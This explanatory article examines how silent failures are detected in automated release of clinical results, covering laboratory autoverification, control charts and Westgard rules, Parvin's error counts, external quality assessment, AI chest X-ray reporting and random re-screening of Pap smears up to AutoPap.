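# Detecting silent failure in automated clinical release systems

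## What automated release is and why its failures can go unseen

Automated release means sending a clinical result or report to the record without anyone checking that case. Hospital laboratories have handled routine blood tests this way since the 1990s, using fixed rules that hold back unusual results, and some makers of imaging software now offer the same for scans that look normal. The main reason is the volume of work. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish university hospital laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report, and puts the country's shortfall of radiologists at 30%.

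Any such service releases some wrong results, as people do. The harder problem is a silent failure, a rise in wrong results that triggers no alarm and that no one notices during routine work. Many services would struggle to detect one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology still relies largely on users' informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events.

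### From patient to record

When a blood sample reaches the laboratory, an analyser measures, for example, its potassium and creatinine. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes the older arrangement, in which a technician evaluates the results and a clinical biochemist evaluates them again before they go to the ward. The biochemist considers the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier results, the time the sample took to arrive, and the analyser's warnings. Çinpolat calls this process subjective and heavily reliant on experience.

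Autoverification is the laboratory form of automated release, in which fixed rules decide which results go out unreviewed. The analyser sends its results to middleware, a program between the instruments and the laboratory's information system. The middleware checks each result against limits the laboratory has set, the analyser's warnings and the patient's last value. A result that passes every rule goes straight to the record. In the Turkish hospital, 71% of results went out without review but only 21% of tubes did, presumably because one held result is enough to bring a tube back to the specialist. A person there therefore still saw something from most tubes.

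Most of these rules apply to one patient at a time. If every potassium value falls slightly, nearly all stay within their limits and pass. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković et al., 2025) therefore advises Croatian laboratories that release results in real time to add a rule that blocks release when the instrument's own quality control fails, and to keep a way to stop the process at any time.

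Chest X-ray reporting has a similar history. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which a junior physician drafts the report, a senior physician checks and signs it, and the signed version goes to the hospital's system. Nash and colleagues propose a different process for the United Kingdom, where the law still requires a human signatory. Software would first class each image as normal or abnormal. A radiologist would report the images classed as abnormal, as before. For those classed as normal, a normal report would go out, and no radiologist would open the image unless the treating clinician asked.

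Under automated release, no radiologist reads the image together with the request. The request matters even when the X-ray is normal, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. Radiology departments also run discrepancy audits, in which they look for disagreements between reports and later readings. Nash and colleagues point out that this check is no longer available once radiologists stop reporting the images.

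### Kinds of error

In a test with a yes-or-no answer, a false positive reports disease in a patient who does not have it, and a false negative reports no disease in a patient who does. Recognising either error requires a reference diagnosis, which is the best available answer for the case and is known in machine learning as the label.

A numerical result counts as wrong when it misses the true value by more than the allowable error, the largest error that clinicians consider harmless. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, note that there are no generally accepted thresholds and that each laboratory director has to set them. A numerical error can also act as a false negative. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high, a reading that is too low can fall within the normal range, and so within the limits for release.

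An isolated error affects one patient, such as when a clot blocks the pipette or someone puts the wrong name on a tube. A systematic error comes from a defect in the system and affects many patients. Its simplest form is bias, which moves all results of a test in one direction. A worn or badly adjusted instrument can also scatter its results more widely without moving their average, which Gruber and colleagues call imprecision, or random error. They also distinguish transient faults, which may be gone by the time anyone next tests the instrument, from faults that persist until someone corrects the cause.

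Automation changes the balance between these kinds, as Nikola Baumann, then director of the Central Clinical Laboratory at the Mayo Clinic, explained to Fantz in *An Interview with Nikola Baumann, PhD, DABCC*. Measurement now has the lowest error rate of any phase of laboratory work, but a measurement error more often affects many patients, and tens or even thousands of results may reach the record before the laboratory notices. Her laboratory reported more than 5.4 million results a year. In one year it detected 15 errors that each affected more than 20 patients, and it caught most of them in real time. That count covers only the errors the laboratory found, and Baumann warned that a laboratory with a very low recorded error rate may simply be poor at detecting errors.

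Failures also differ in how suddenly they begin. In a sudden shift, the error rate jumps, for instance when someone enters a wrong threshold or loads a faulty batch of reagent. Slow drift builds up over weeks or years, and no single day looks different from the day before. In its broad sense, drift means any change over time in the inputs, the system, or the relation between the inputs and the correct answers. New scanners and an ageing population change the inputs. A revised definition of the disease changes the relation, because the same image now has a different correct answer.

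Detection delay is the time, or the number of results released, between the start of a failure and its discovery. It determines the size of the look-back, the search through released results for those the failure made wrong. Baumann gave the example of an error that ran for two years and affected about one result in 500, where even finding the affected patients is a challenge.

### Why a false negative stays hidden

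A positive result usually leads to another test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Doctors send most patients with a positive result on to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries that serves as the reference. If the stress test was wrong, the angiogram reveals the error during ordinary care. Most patients with a negative result go home, and unless something else points to disease, they don't get the angiogram that would reveal an error.

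The difference persists even when a person reviews every case. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes software at the Mayo Clinic that sorts individual blood cells to find traces of leukaemia after treatment. Reviewers can easily catch false positives because they closely examine the cells the software marks as leukaemic. Missed leukaemic cells are harder to catch because they could be in any of the normal groups.

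Clinicians catch some laboratory errors because they repeat the test when a value looks strange. Baumann observed that they often accept a plausible repeat result and never tell the laboratory. A falsely normal result in a patient who was expected to be well does not prompt a repeat test.

Estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only selected patients receive the reference examination, a problem statisticians have long known as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats it as closely related to what machine-learning researchers call selective labels. In a heart-disease data set analysed in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors had verified the disease status of only 97 of 6,745 patients with negative tests, or 1.4%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors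 give the reference examination only to patients who test positive, the test looks better at finding disease than it is. A service that follows up only positives will record no false negatives, however many it releases.

Some missed patients are eventually diagnosed, but late. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* followed 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose general practitioners had requested a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The first X-ray was negative in 17.7% of them. Those patients were diagnosed a median of 204 days after the X-ray, compared with 43 days for patients whose X-ray was positive. Radiologists, not software, wrote most reports in that period, but the figure still shows how long it can take to learn that a patient with a negative X-ray has cancer. It probably understates the delay, because the study excludes patients whose negative X-ray came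 more than a year before diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a similar gap in the LungIMPACT trial. Among patients with confirmed cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days when the radiologist and the software had both called the X-ray normal, and 38 days when both had called it abnormal. Some of the X-rays called normal may have shown no visible tumour.

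Missed disease takes longer still to show up in screening, because the people screened have no symptoms to bring them back. The usual measure is the interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due. For MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography with 106,000 women, Lund University reported that it took until December 2025 for all participants to complete two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) could then compare the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. A service that waited for such figures would release results for two years before learning of a failure.

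*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a service in which nobody reviews the images that software classifies as negative, using 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had already graded. For diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages sight, the share of diseased images that the service found fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. The software's threshold had been set on a separate data set to catch 99% of disease. The loss of 3.3 percentage points implies that the software caught at most about 96.7% on the new images. The researchers could measure this loss because specialists had graded every photograph, whereas in live use nobody would have reviewed the images that the software missed.

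The asymmetry has exceptions. A false positive can escape notice if treatment starts at once, because a patient who stays well may seem to have been cured. A false negative can surface quickly if another test contradicts it. This happened in 2021, when a Wolverhampton laboratory issued false negative COVID-19 results. According to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA, 2022), an unusual number of these followed positive rapid tests.

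### What the positivity rate can show

Since nobody collects the truth about negative cases, a service may try to watch its own output. The obvious number is the positivity rate, the share of results that the system reports as positive or abnormal. Three quantities determine it. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test reports as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it reports as negative. True positives and false positives add up to all positives, so:

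positivity rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose prevalence is 10%, sensitivity 90% and specificity 98%. This prevalence is realistic for chest X-rays, for which *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20%. The positivity rate is then 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 10.8%. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the rate drops to 7.8%. The rate also drops to 7.8% if sensitivity and specificity stay the same but prevalence falls to about 6.6%.

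| Per 10,000 patients | Normal working | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Prevalence falls to 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 | 659 |
| True positives | 900 | 600 | 593 |
| False positives | 180 | 180 | 187 |
| All positives | 1,080 | 780 | 780 |
| False negatives | 100 | 400 | 66 |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 1.1% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The fall in sensitivity would miss six times as many patients as the fall in prevalence, but nobody can tell from the outputs alone which has happened. Following up every positive case hardly helps, because 77% of positives are genuine after the fall in sensitivity and 76% after the fall in prevalence. A failure can even leave the positivity rate unchanged. If sensitivity falls to 60% while prevalence rises to about 15.2%, as it might in an epidemic, the rate stays at 10.8%.

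Epidemiologists use the same identity in the other direction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, solve it for prevalence:

prevalence = (positivity rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works only if the sensitivity and specificity are already known. An analyst who sees 7.8% and assumes that sensitivity is still 90% will calculate a prevalence of 6.6% and conclude that the disease has become rarer, even though the service is missing four in ten patients who have it. Good values for sensitivity and specificity are also hard to get. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which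 an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

In the worked example, a service that handles 1,000 patients a day would normally miss 10 diseased patients daily. After the fall in sensitivity it would miss 40, and each further day before the fall was detected would add 30 patients to the look-back.

### Where evidence can come from

A service needs information beyond the single released result to tell a failing test from a changing population, and it can get this from four sources. The first is control samples, which are materials of known value that the laboratory measures like patient samples to test the instrument. The second is the stream of patients' own results, which patient-based quality control tracks with a running statistic such as the daily average potassium. In *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method*, this average gave earlier warning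 of systematic errors than control samples did but detected random errors less well. The third is an audit sample, a set of released cases that a person or a second method re-examines. The fourth is later outcomes, such as interval cancers, and comparison with others, such as external quality assessment, in which a scheme sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers.

The Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for traces of leukaemia combines several of these checks. Seheult and colleagues process a prepared test file at the start of each user's shift, compare each specimen's data with the software's training data, and have an expert re-examine 14 randomly chosen negative cases a month. They also count how often technologists correct the software's output. This last check requires a technologist to review every case, so a service with automated release could not use it.

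## Checking the instrument with samples of known value, from 1950

Unlike a released patient result, a control sample has a known correct answer. If a control serum contains 4.0 mmol/l of potassium and the analyser reports 4.4, something is wrong with the measurement, regardless of any change in the patients. Control samples therefore avoid the ambiguity of the positivity rate. The laboratory still has to decide how large a deviation should stop the release of results and how often to measure the controls.

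### The control chart

In 1931, Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a method for judging how large a variation in a factory process should cause concern. Every routine process varies a little, so he calculated limits for that ordinary variation and treated a measurement outside them as a sign that the process had broken down.

Levey and Jennings brought the method into clinical laboratories in 1950. As Westgard recounts in *QC*, they measured patient specimens in duplicate, which was awkward because the true value differed from one specimen to the next. Henry and Segalove (1952), in *Running of Standards in Clinical Chemistry*, repeatedly measured one stable reference sample and plotted each value. Laboratories still do this, although they usually call the plot a Levey-Jennings chart.

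To set up a chart, the laboratory measures the control material at least 20 times while the method is working normally. It calculates the mean and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the values scatter, and draws lines at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about 68% of later values will fall within 1 SD of the mean, 95% within 2 SD and 99.7% within 3 SD. Staff then plot each new control value against these lines.

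These limits are based on the instrument's past behaviour, not on harm to patients. A very precise analyser can trigger an alarm over a change that no doctor would care about, and a poor one can produce dangerous errors without exceeding its limits. The laboratory therefore has to set the allowable error separately.

### False alarms and missed shifts

Narrow limits detect more faults but raise more false alarms. With limits at 2 SD, a single control on an instrument that is working properly falls outside them about 5% of the time. If the laboratory runs two controls at each check, about 9% of checks give a false alarm. Limits at 3 SD reduce that to about 0.5%, but a moderate fault can then go undetected through several checks.

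False alarms take up staff time, and staff who see many of them begin to assume that the next one is false too. Michele Adler, a technical specialist at Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania, told Paxton (2015) that her staff had to repeat about 20% of controls with limits at 2 SD, but only 2% to 3% with limits at 3 SD. In a 1994 survey that an instrument maker's representative described to Paxton, 95% of participants admitted that they simply measured the same vial again when a control failed.

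James Westgard, a clinical chemist, looked for a better compromise. During a sabbatical in Uppsala in 1976 and 1977, he and his colleagues began to calculate how often different rules would raise false alarms and how often they would detect real errors. In 1981 he and three co-authors published a procedure that applies several limits at once. Laboratories call these limits the Westgard rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it mainly detects |
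|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One control beyond 2 SD | Nothing by itself; a warning to check the other rules |
| 1-3s | One control beyond 3 SD | A large error of any kind |
| 2-2s | Two consecutive controls beyond 2 SD on the same side | A shift |
| R-4s | One control above +2 SD and another in the same group below −2 SD | Wider scatter |
| 4-1s | Four consecutive controls beyond 1 SD on the same side | A smaller shift |
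| 10x | Ten consecutive controls on the same side of the mean | A small, lasting shift |

The combination works because some patterns are much rarer than a single high value. When an instrument is working properly, two controls both land more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side in about one check in 1,000, compared with one in four after a shift of 2 SD.

A reader quoted in Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* points out that the 1981 article uses the last two rules, 4-1s and 10x, to reject results, whereas a later book by Westgard also offers them only as warnings, to reduce false rejections.

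### Counting the wrong results that get out

Suppose a laboratory runs two controls after every 1,000 patient results and stops if either falls beyond 3 SD. This interval is plausible for a large hospital. Baumann told Paxton that her Mayo Clinic laboratory handled more than 600 samples an hour at busy times and ran controls for its high-volume tests every two hours.

A fault now raises every result by 2 SD. A control crosses the upper limit only if its own random error adds at least 1 SD more, which has a probability of 0.159. The probability that neither control crosses it is 0.841 × 0.841, or about 0.71, so each check has a probability of about 0.29 of detecting the fault. Detection takes 1/0.29, or 3.4, checks on average. We assume, as does Bio-Rad (2025), a maker of control materials, that the fault begins on average halfway between two checks. The first check then comes after only half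 an interval, so about 2,900 results are released before the alarm.

Most of those results are still good enough to use. If the allowable error is 4 SD, a result is unacceptable only when random error adds more than 2 SD to the shift, which happens in about 2.3% of cases. About 66 patients therefore receive an unacceptable result.

Curtis Parvin, a statistician who later joined Bio-Rad, proposed this kind of count as the way to judge a control plan. He told Paxton that the older theory could say how likely a rule was to detect an error but offered no guidance on how often to run controls. In 1997 he and Ann Gronowski therefore calculated the expected number of unacceptable results that a laboratory produces before it detects a failure. For a shift of one given size, the calculation above amounts to:

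expected unacceptable results = N × (1/p − 1/2) × q

Here N is the number of patient results between checks, p is the probability that one check raises the alarm, and q is the additional share of results that the fault makes unacceptable. The count is proportional to N. If the laboratory in the example ran its controls after every 100 results, about 7 patients would receive an unacceptable result instead of 66.

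United States rules require a laboratory to run at least two control materials of different concentrations each day for a test that gives a number, regardless of how many patients it tests. In *Frequency of QC Testing*, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams compare two laboratories that follow this rule, one with 50 patients a day and the other with 300. If a fault at midday makes 40% of results unreliable and the next check detects it, the small laboratory releases about 10 unreliable results and the large one about 60. All three work for Bio-Rad, which profits when laboratories buy more control material, but the sixfold difference follows directly from the patient numbers.

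An alarm also starts a look-back. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to withhold results when a control fails. After correcting the error, the laboratory must re-examine patient samples, including those measured since the last successful check (*Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories*, 2025). A look-back that stops at the last successful check can miss many of the affected results, because a moderate fault often goes undetected through one or more checks. The table uses the same control plan throughout and varies the size of the shift.

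| Size of shift | Chance that a check raises the alarm | Results released before the alarm | Unacceptable results among them | Unacceptable results released before the last passed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 4.5% | 21,700 | 28 | 27 |
| 2 SD | 29% | 2,900 | 66 | 47 |
| 3 SD | 75% | 830 | 132 | 33 |
| 4 SD | 97% | 530 | 263 | 7 |

A shift of 4 SD produces the largest number of unacceptable results, but nearly all of them come after the last passed check, where the laboratory will look for them. After a shift of 2 SD, 47 of the 66 unacceptable results come before the last passed check, which appeared to confirm them. Parvin's later model focuses on these "final" results, which the laboratory can no longer correct.

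Adding the 2-2s rule within each check raises the probability of detecting the 2 SD shift from 29% to 41% and lowers the number of unacceptable results from 66 to about 44. False alarms rise only slightly, from one in 185 checks to one in 159. Setting the limits at 2 SD would cut the number of unacceptable results to 19 but cause a false alarm in one of every 11 checks. If staff measure both controls again after every alarm and carry on when the second attempt passes, the probability of detection falls from 29% to under 9% per check, and about 250 patients receive an unacceptable result.

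All these figures depend on a simple model of how instruments fail. Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, object that Parvin's model assumes an instrument shifts once and stays shifted until the laboratory notices. They see no reason why an instrument that has drifted should not drift again. In their earlier work, the single-shift assumption led to the implausible result that wider limits did not always increase the risk of missed errors. This result disappeared once they allowed further shifts.

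Schmidt and colleagues also simulated the Westgard rules against a plain chart with a single limit, running 100,000 trials for each scenario. The rules did slightly better when the allowable error was 2 SD, but the advantage disappeared by 4 SD. This seems to conflict with the gain from 66 to 44, but their simulation counts an error as missed only if the shift itself exceeds the allowable error. A plain chart detects a shift of more than 4 SD almost at once, so the extra rules add little. Their value depends on whether a laboratory is concerned about moderate shifts that push the error in only some patients' results past the allowable amount.

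The calculations also treat each control result as independent of the one before. Winkel and Zhang note in *Serial Correlation of Quality Control Data* that successive results can be correlated, which may produce more false alarms and fewer true ones on an ordinary chart. The figures in the table would then be too favourable.

### What control samples miss

A control shows how the instrument was working when the control was measured. According to a second Bio-Rad (2025) article, modern analysers carry out each test largely independently, so a good control result is weaker evidence about the patient samples that follow. A malfunction that starts just after one check goes undetected until the next, and controls may completely miss a transient fault, such as an air bubble in a tube.

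Well-timed controls can reduce this risk. Parvin advised laboratories to run controls just before any planned maintenance or calibration, because the adjustment may remove both a fault and the evidence of it. He also recommended keeping the interval between checks shorter than the time a laboratory needs to correct its results. Baumann told Paxton that many laboratories instead run controls when it suits the staff, such as at a change of shift.

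Control material can mislead a laboratory because it may not react like fresh patient blood, a defect that laboratories call non-commutability. Commercial controls have to stay stable for months, so makers add preservatives and often dry the material. Suppose a new batch of reagent makes patients' results 8% too low but still gives the correct result for the control. The control chart will show no change, even though every patient result is wrong. Sometimes the control result shifts while patients' results stay accurate, and a laboratory that recalibrates to bring the control back on target will introduce a bias into the patients' results.

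Napit and Shashack (2024), in *Moving average quality control*, date wider concern about this problem to the 2000s. One remedy was to use untreated human samples, frozen at −80 °C, as controls, but laboratories struggled to collect enough for daily use and storage was expensive. The problem also encouraged interest in averaging patients' own results, which needs no artificial material. Napit and Shashack regard this method as a supplement to control samples.

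Controls can also miss an error when one company supplies both the controls and the calibrators, the materials of known concentration that set the instrument's scale. If a calibrator contains less of a substance than its label states, the instrument will read every sample too high. If the company used the same faulty calibrator to assign the control's target value, that target will be too high by the same amount. The control's result will then match its target even though every patient's result is too high.

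Under ISO 15189, according to Westgard (2025) in *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC*, laboratories should consider using controls from an independent supplier and avoid starting a new batch of controls on the same day as a new batch of reagent or calibrator. A laboratory that changes both together cannot detect a jump by comparing new control values with old ones.

Some specialists would instead use the manufacturer's own reference materials to check for bias. These materials have values linked to a recognised reference, so a laboratory can use them to test whether the system still measures what the manufacturer claims. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposal as controversial. *Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories* reports the objections, which include the cost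 and the use of a material for daily monitoring when it was designed to establish a true value. A manufacturer's material also can't expose an error in the value that the manufacturer assigned.

Control samples also bypass every step before the analyser, such as drawing the patient's blood, labelling the tube and transporting it at the right temperature. No control rule can therefore detect a tube with the wrong patient's name on it. A technical director at Sysmex, an instrument maker, told Paxton that only about 15% of laboratory errors come from the measurement itself, though this is a vendor's figure and the share depends on how a laboratory counts errors.

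### Comparing laboratories with each other

External quality assessment can reveal some errors that a laboratory's own controls miss. Participants measure the organiser's samples without knowing the expected answer, and the organiser reports how far each result was from a target value. If a laboratory's calibrator and controls are wrong by the same amount, its results in the scheme will be poor even though its own control chart stays flat.

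How well this works depends on the target value against which results are compared. The strongest comparison uses a value from a reference method, because it reveals even a bias that every participant shares. Such values are expensive, and the organiser's samples can be non-commutable too, in which case different makers' instruments may give different results for the processed sample even though their results for patients agree. To avoid blaming laboratories for that, organisers often compare each one only with others that use the same equipment. This shows whether a laboratory has departed from its group, but it can miss an error in the manufacturer's calibration, which shifts the group average as well. Such an error can affect several hospitals at once, as happened in England with HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes.

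The delay is long compared with that of a laboratory's own controls. Suppose a scheme sends samples every 30 days and reports two weeks after the laboratory measures them. A fault that begins at a random moment will run for about 15 days before the next sample arrives and 14 more before the report. At 1,000 results a day, the laboratory will release about 29,000 in that time. With the same 2 SD shift and 4 SD allowable error as before, about 660 of them would be unacceptable, ten times as many as under the laboratory's own controls. The number would be higher if the fault did not show in the first report, which could happen because one or two samples may not be enough to distinguish a moderate bias from random scatter.

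Manufacturers offer a quicker comparison using the controls that laboratories already run. Sysmex had about 12,000 analysers in such a programme when Paxton wrote, and participants could compare their control data in real time. A laboratory can learn within a day or so that its instrument has drifted from the others, although the comparison still relies on the manufacturer's materials.

External schemes, too, mostly test the measurement. The organiser's sample arrives ready to test, often in a recognisable container, and staff may take more care with it than with a routine tube. Some schemes add exercises on the steps before and after measurement, but these exercises can't show what happened to a particular patient's sample.

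### The 2025 recommendations and the objections to them

ISO 15189 specifies what a laboratory must achieve but mostly leaves the method open. In 2025 a task force of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) published recommendations on how to meet the standard's requirements for internal quality control, the checks a laboratory runs on itself. Practices vary around the world, and several members of the task force had earlier worked on the federation's survey of its member societies, which Wheeler, Blasutig and colleagues (2023) reported in *Quality standards and internal quality control practices in medical laboratories*.

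According to Westgard's summary, the recommendations ask each laboratory to plan its controls in a structured way and to decide both how often to run them and how many patient results may pass between two checks. The laboratory should consider how clinically important the test is, how soon doctors use the result, and whether it can measure the sample again. It often can't repeat a blood gas measurement, because the sample changes too quickly.

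The recommendations also use the sigma metric, which is the allowable error minus any bias, divided by the SD. In the worked example it is 4 before the fault and 2 after it. A higher value means the method has more room for error before patients' results become unacceptable, so the laboratory can run controls less often.

Westgard welcomes most of this. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189 required laboratories to design their control systems, whereas the 2022 edition requires them only to have a procedure, and he thinks the new advice restores the duty to plan. He also praises the task force for keeping control samples when others want to replace them with patient averages or constant external assessment. He has a stake in the recommendations because they retain the rules that bear his name and his company sells training and tools for quality control.

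His main objection concerns measurement uncertainty, the range around a result within which the true value probably lies. The recommendations devote about a page to it. One of their formulas combines scatter and bias:

uncertainty = 2 × √(scatter² + bias²)

Scatter is the SD as a percentage of the mean. If it is 3% and the bias is 4%, the uncertainty is 10%. The recommendations also allow a laboratory to leave out a bias it considers acceptable or very small compared with the scatter, and report twice the scatter alone. With the same 3% scatter, the stated uncertainty would then be 6% even if there were an unnoticed bias of 4%. Westgard points out that the calculation also omits the uncertainty in the reference and calibrator values, which the manufacturer has to supply. The recommendations do not adopt a newer proposal to estimate uncertainty by measuring a separate control for at least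 60 days.

*Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories*, a commentary from the quality commission of an Italian laboratory society, rejects the recommendations altogether as not useful to laboratories, arguing that they depart significantly from ISO 15189 and conflict with the scientific literature. The society's own guidance follows the standard clause by clause. It asks laboratories to abandon the 1-2s rule and reduce false alarms to a few a day, so that staff have time to investigate each one properly.

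Neither side has good figures on what laboratories do. The Italian commentary cites a 2024 survey by UK NEQAS, a British organiser of external quality assessment. Every laboratory that responded appeared to comply with the standard, but only 127 of about 1,200 participants responded.

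## Re-reading a random sample of negative cases, from 1988

Control samples suit an analyser, which treats every tube the same way, but are less useful when the result depends on someone's judgement of an image. For those results, laboratories have long had a second person re-read some of the cases that the first called negative. Cervical smears have the longest record of this practice.

In a Pap test, or smear, a clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A trained technician, called a cytotechnologist, searches many thousands of normal cells for a few abnormal ones, which range from doubtful cells through low-grade and high-grade lesions to cancer. A pathologist confirms the slides that the technician marks as abnormal, but nobody re-reads the negative ones unless a rule requires it.

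### The 10% rule

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories paid technicians by the slide, that overworked technicians were missing abnormal cells, and that women had developed cancer after their smears were wrongly reported as normal. Congress responded in 1988 with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The law called for random re-screening of negative smears, and the regulations that followed set the minimum at 10%.

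The current regulation, published in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), requires an experienced or senior reader to re-examine the slides from at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory must select these cases at random from its whole caseload and include women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The reviewer must finish before the laboratory reports the result, so unlike an audit of released cases, the review also corrects some errors before they reach a patient.

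When a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the regulations also require the laboratory to re-read all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still holds. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report. Each year the laboratory must count the negative slides that were reclassified after re-screening and compare each reader's record with its overall figures. The regulations limit each reader to 100 slides in 24 hours.

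Including high-risk women helps to find errors but complicates the statistics. If the reviewers take extra slides from a group with more disease, the combined sample will overstate the error rate for everyone else, so the laboratory must count the two groups separately. This matters more as screening programmes switch to testing first for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. According to CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists now tells laboratories that the 10% they re-read should include negative smears taken because the woman had tested positive for HPV.

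### What re-screening found

The idea of estimating missed disease from a sample of negatives predates the American rule. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how, in the early 1970s, the Christie Hospital in Manchester recalled a sample of women with negative smears and tested them again three months later. The hospital assumed that the share of positives among the retests applied to all its negative results. A new smear can reveal disease even when the first slide contained no abnormal cells, which re-reading that slide cannot do.

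*Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found false negative rates from under 1% to 93% in published re-screening results. Some researchers had divided the missed slides by all the negatives they re-read, and others by all the abnormal slides. For 2,124 randomly chosen negative slides at one university laboratory, the first method gave a rate of 0.2% and the second gave 1.6%.

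Researchers also chose their slides in different ways. The table shows some of the results CDC collected, all for doubtful cells or worse.

| Laboratory | Negative slides re-read | Share abnormal on re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Random sample from one year | 0.7% |
| State laboratory | All slides from a high-risk group in one year | 1.5% |
| State laboratory | Slides from the five years before a high-grade lesion or cancer | 13.6% |
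| University laboratory | Random sample | 0.2% |
| Independent laboratory | Random sample drawn over 15 years | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| Two teaching centres | 17 slides from the two years before a high-grade lesion or cancer | 94.1% |

The state laboratory's error rate appears to vary twentyfold depending on which slides its staff re-screened. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how often the laboratory misses abnormal cells overall, and CDC advises that an accurate rate depends on random re-screening.

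In the laboratories with random samples, the estimated share of abnormal slides missed ranged from about 2% to 12%. These estimates are probably too low, because the second reader misses abnormal cells too. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, measured this with data from a trial of 25,124 slides. The trial compared ordinary practice with AutoPap, an automated slide reader, which gave the researchers a separate way to find missed slides. In routine re-screening, readers missed 73% of the abnormal slides they re-examined, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading.

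The re-screeners found 11 missed slides. If those were 27% of the missed slides in the sample, it contained about 41, and both readers missed about 30. A laboratory that re-reads 10% of its negatives and multiplies by ten would have estimated 110 missed slides, when the real number was closer to 410.

Laboratories' estimates of their own sensitivity show the effect. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most American laboratories calculate from re-screening that their sensitivity is well above 95%, while large blinded studies consistently put it at around 80%.

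### AutoPap and the slides that nobody reads

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap in September 1995 to re-screen smears that a person had already classed as normal (FDA, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System*, 1996). Its maker, NeoPath, then asked to use it for the first reading, to pick out slides that no person needed to examine.

The FDA's advisory panel turned this down in September 1996. Citeline's *In Brief* reported that NeoPath returned with new data on about 31,500 slides. The panel then voted 8 to 0 in favour, with conditions. The FDA approved the new use in May 1998, so automated release of a cancer screening result is nearly three decades old.

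The machine scans each slide with a video microscope, and its software scores how likely the slide is to contain abnormal cells. Under the approval statement, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap may classify up to 25% of the slides it processes as needing no further review and must select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories may not use it on slides they consider high-risk. According to Oncology News International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, these include smears from women with an earlier abnormal result, HIV infection or bleeding after menopause.

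*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) compared two processes on the same slides. In the ordinary process, a cytotechnologist read every slide and a colleague re-read a random 10% for quality control. In the AutoPap process, the lowest-scoring quarter of slides went to the archive without being read. Cytotechnologists who could see each slide's score read the rest, and colleagues re-read roughly the highest-scoring 15%.

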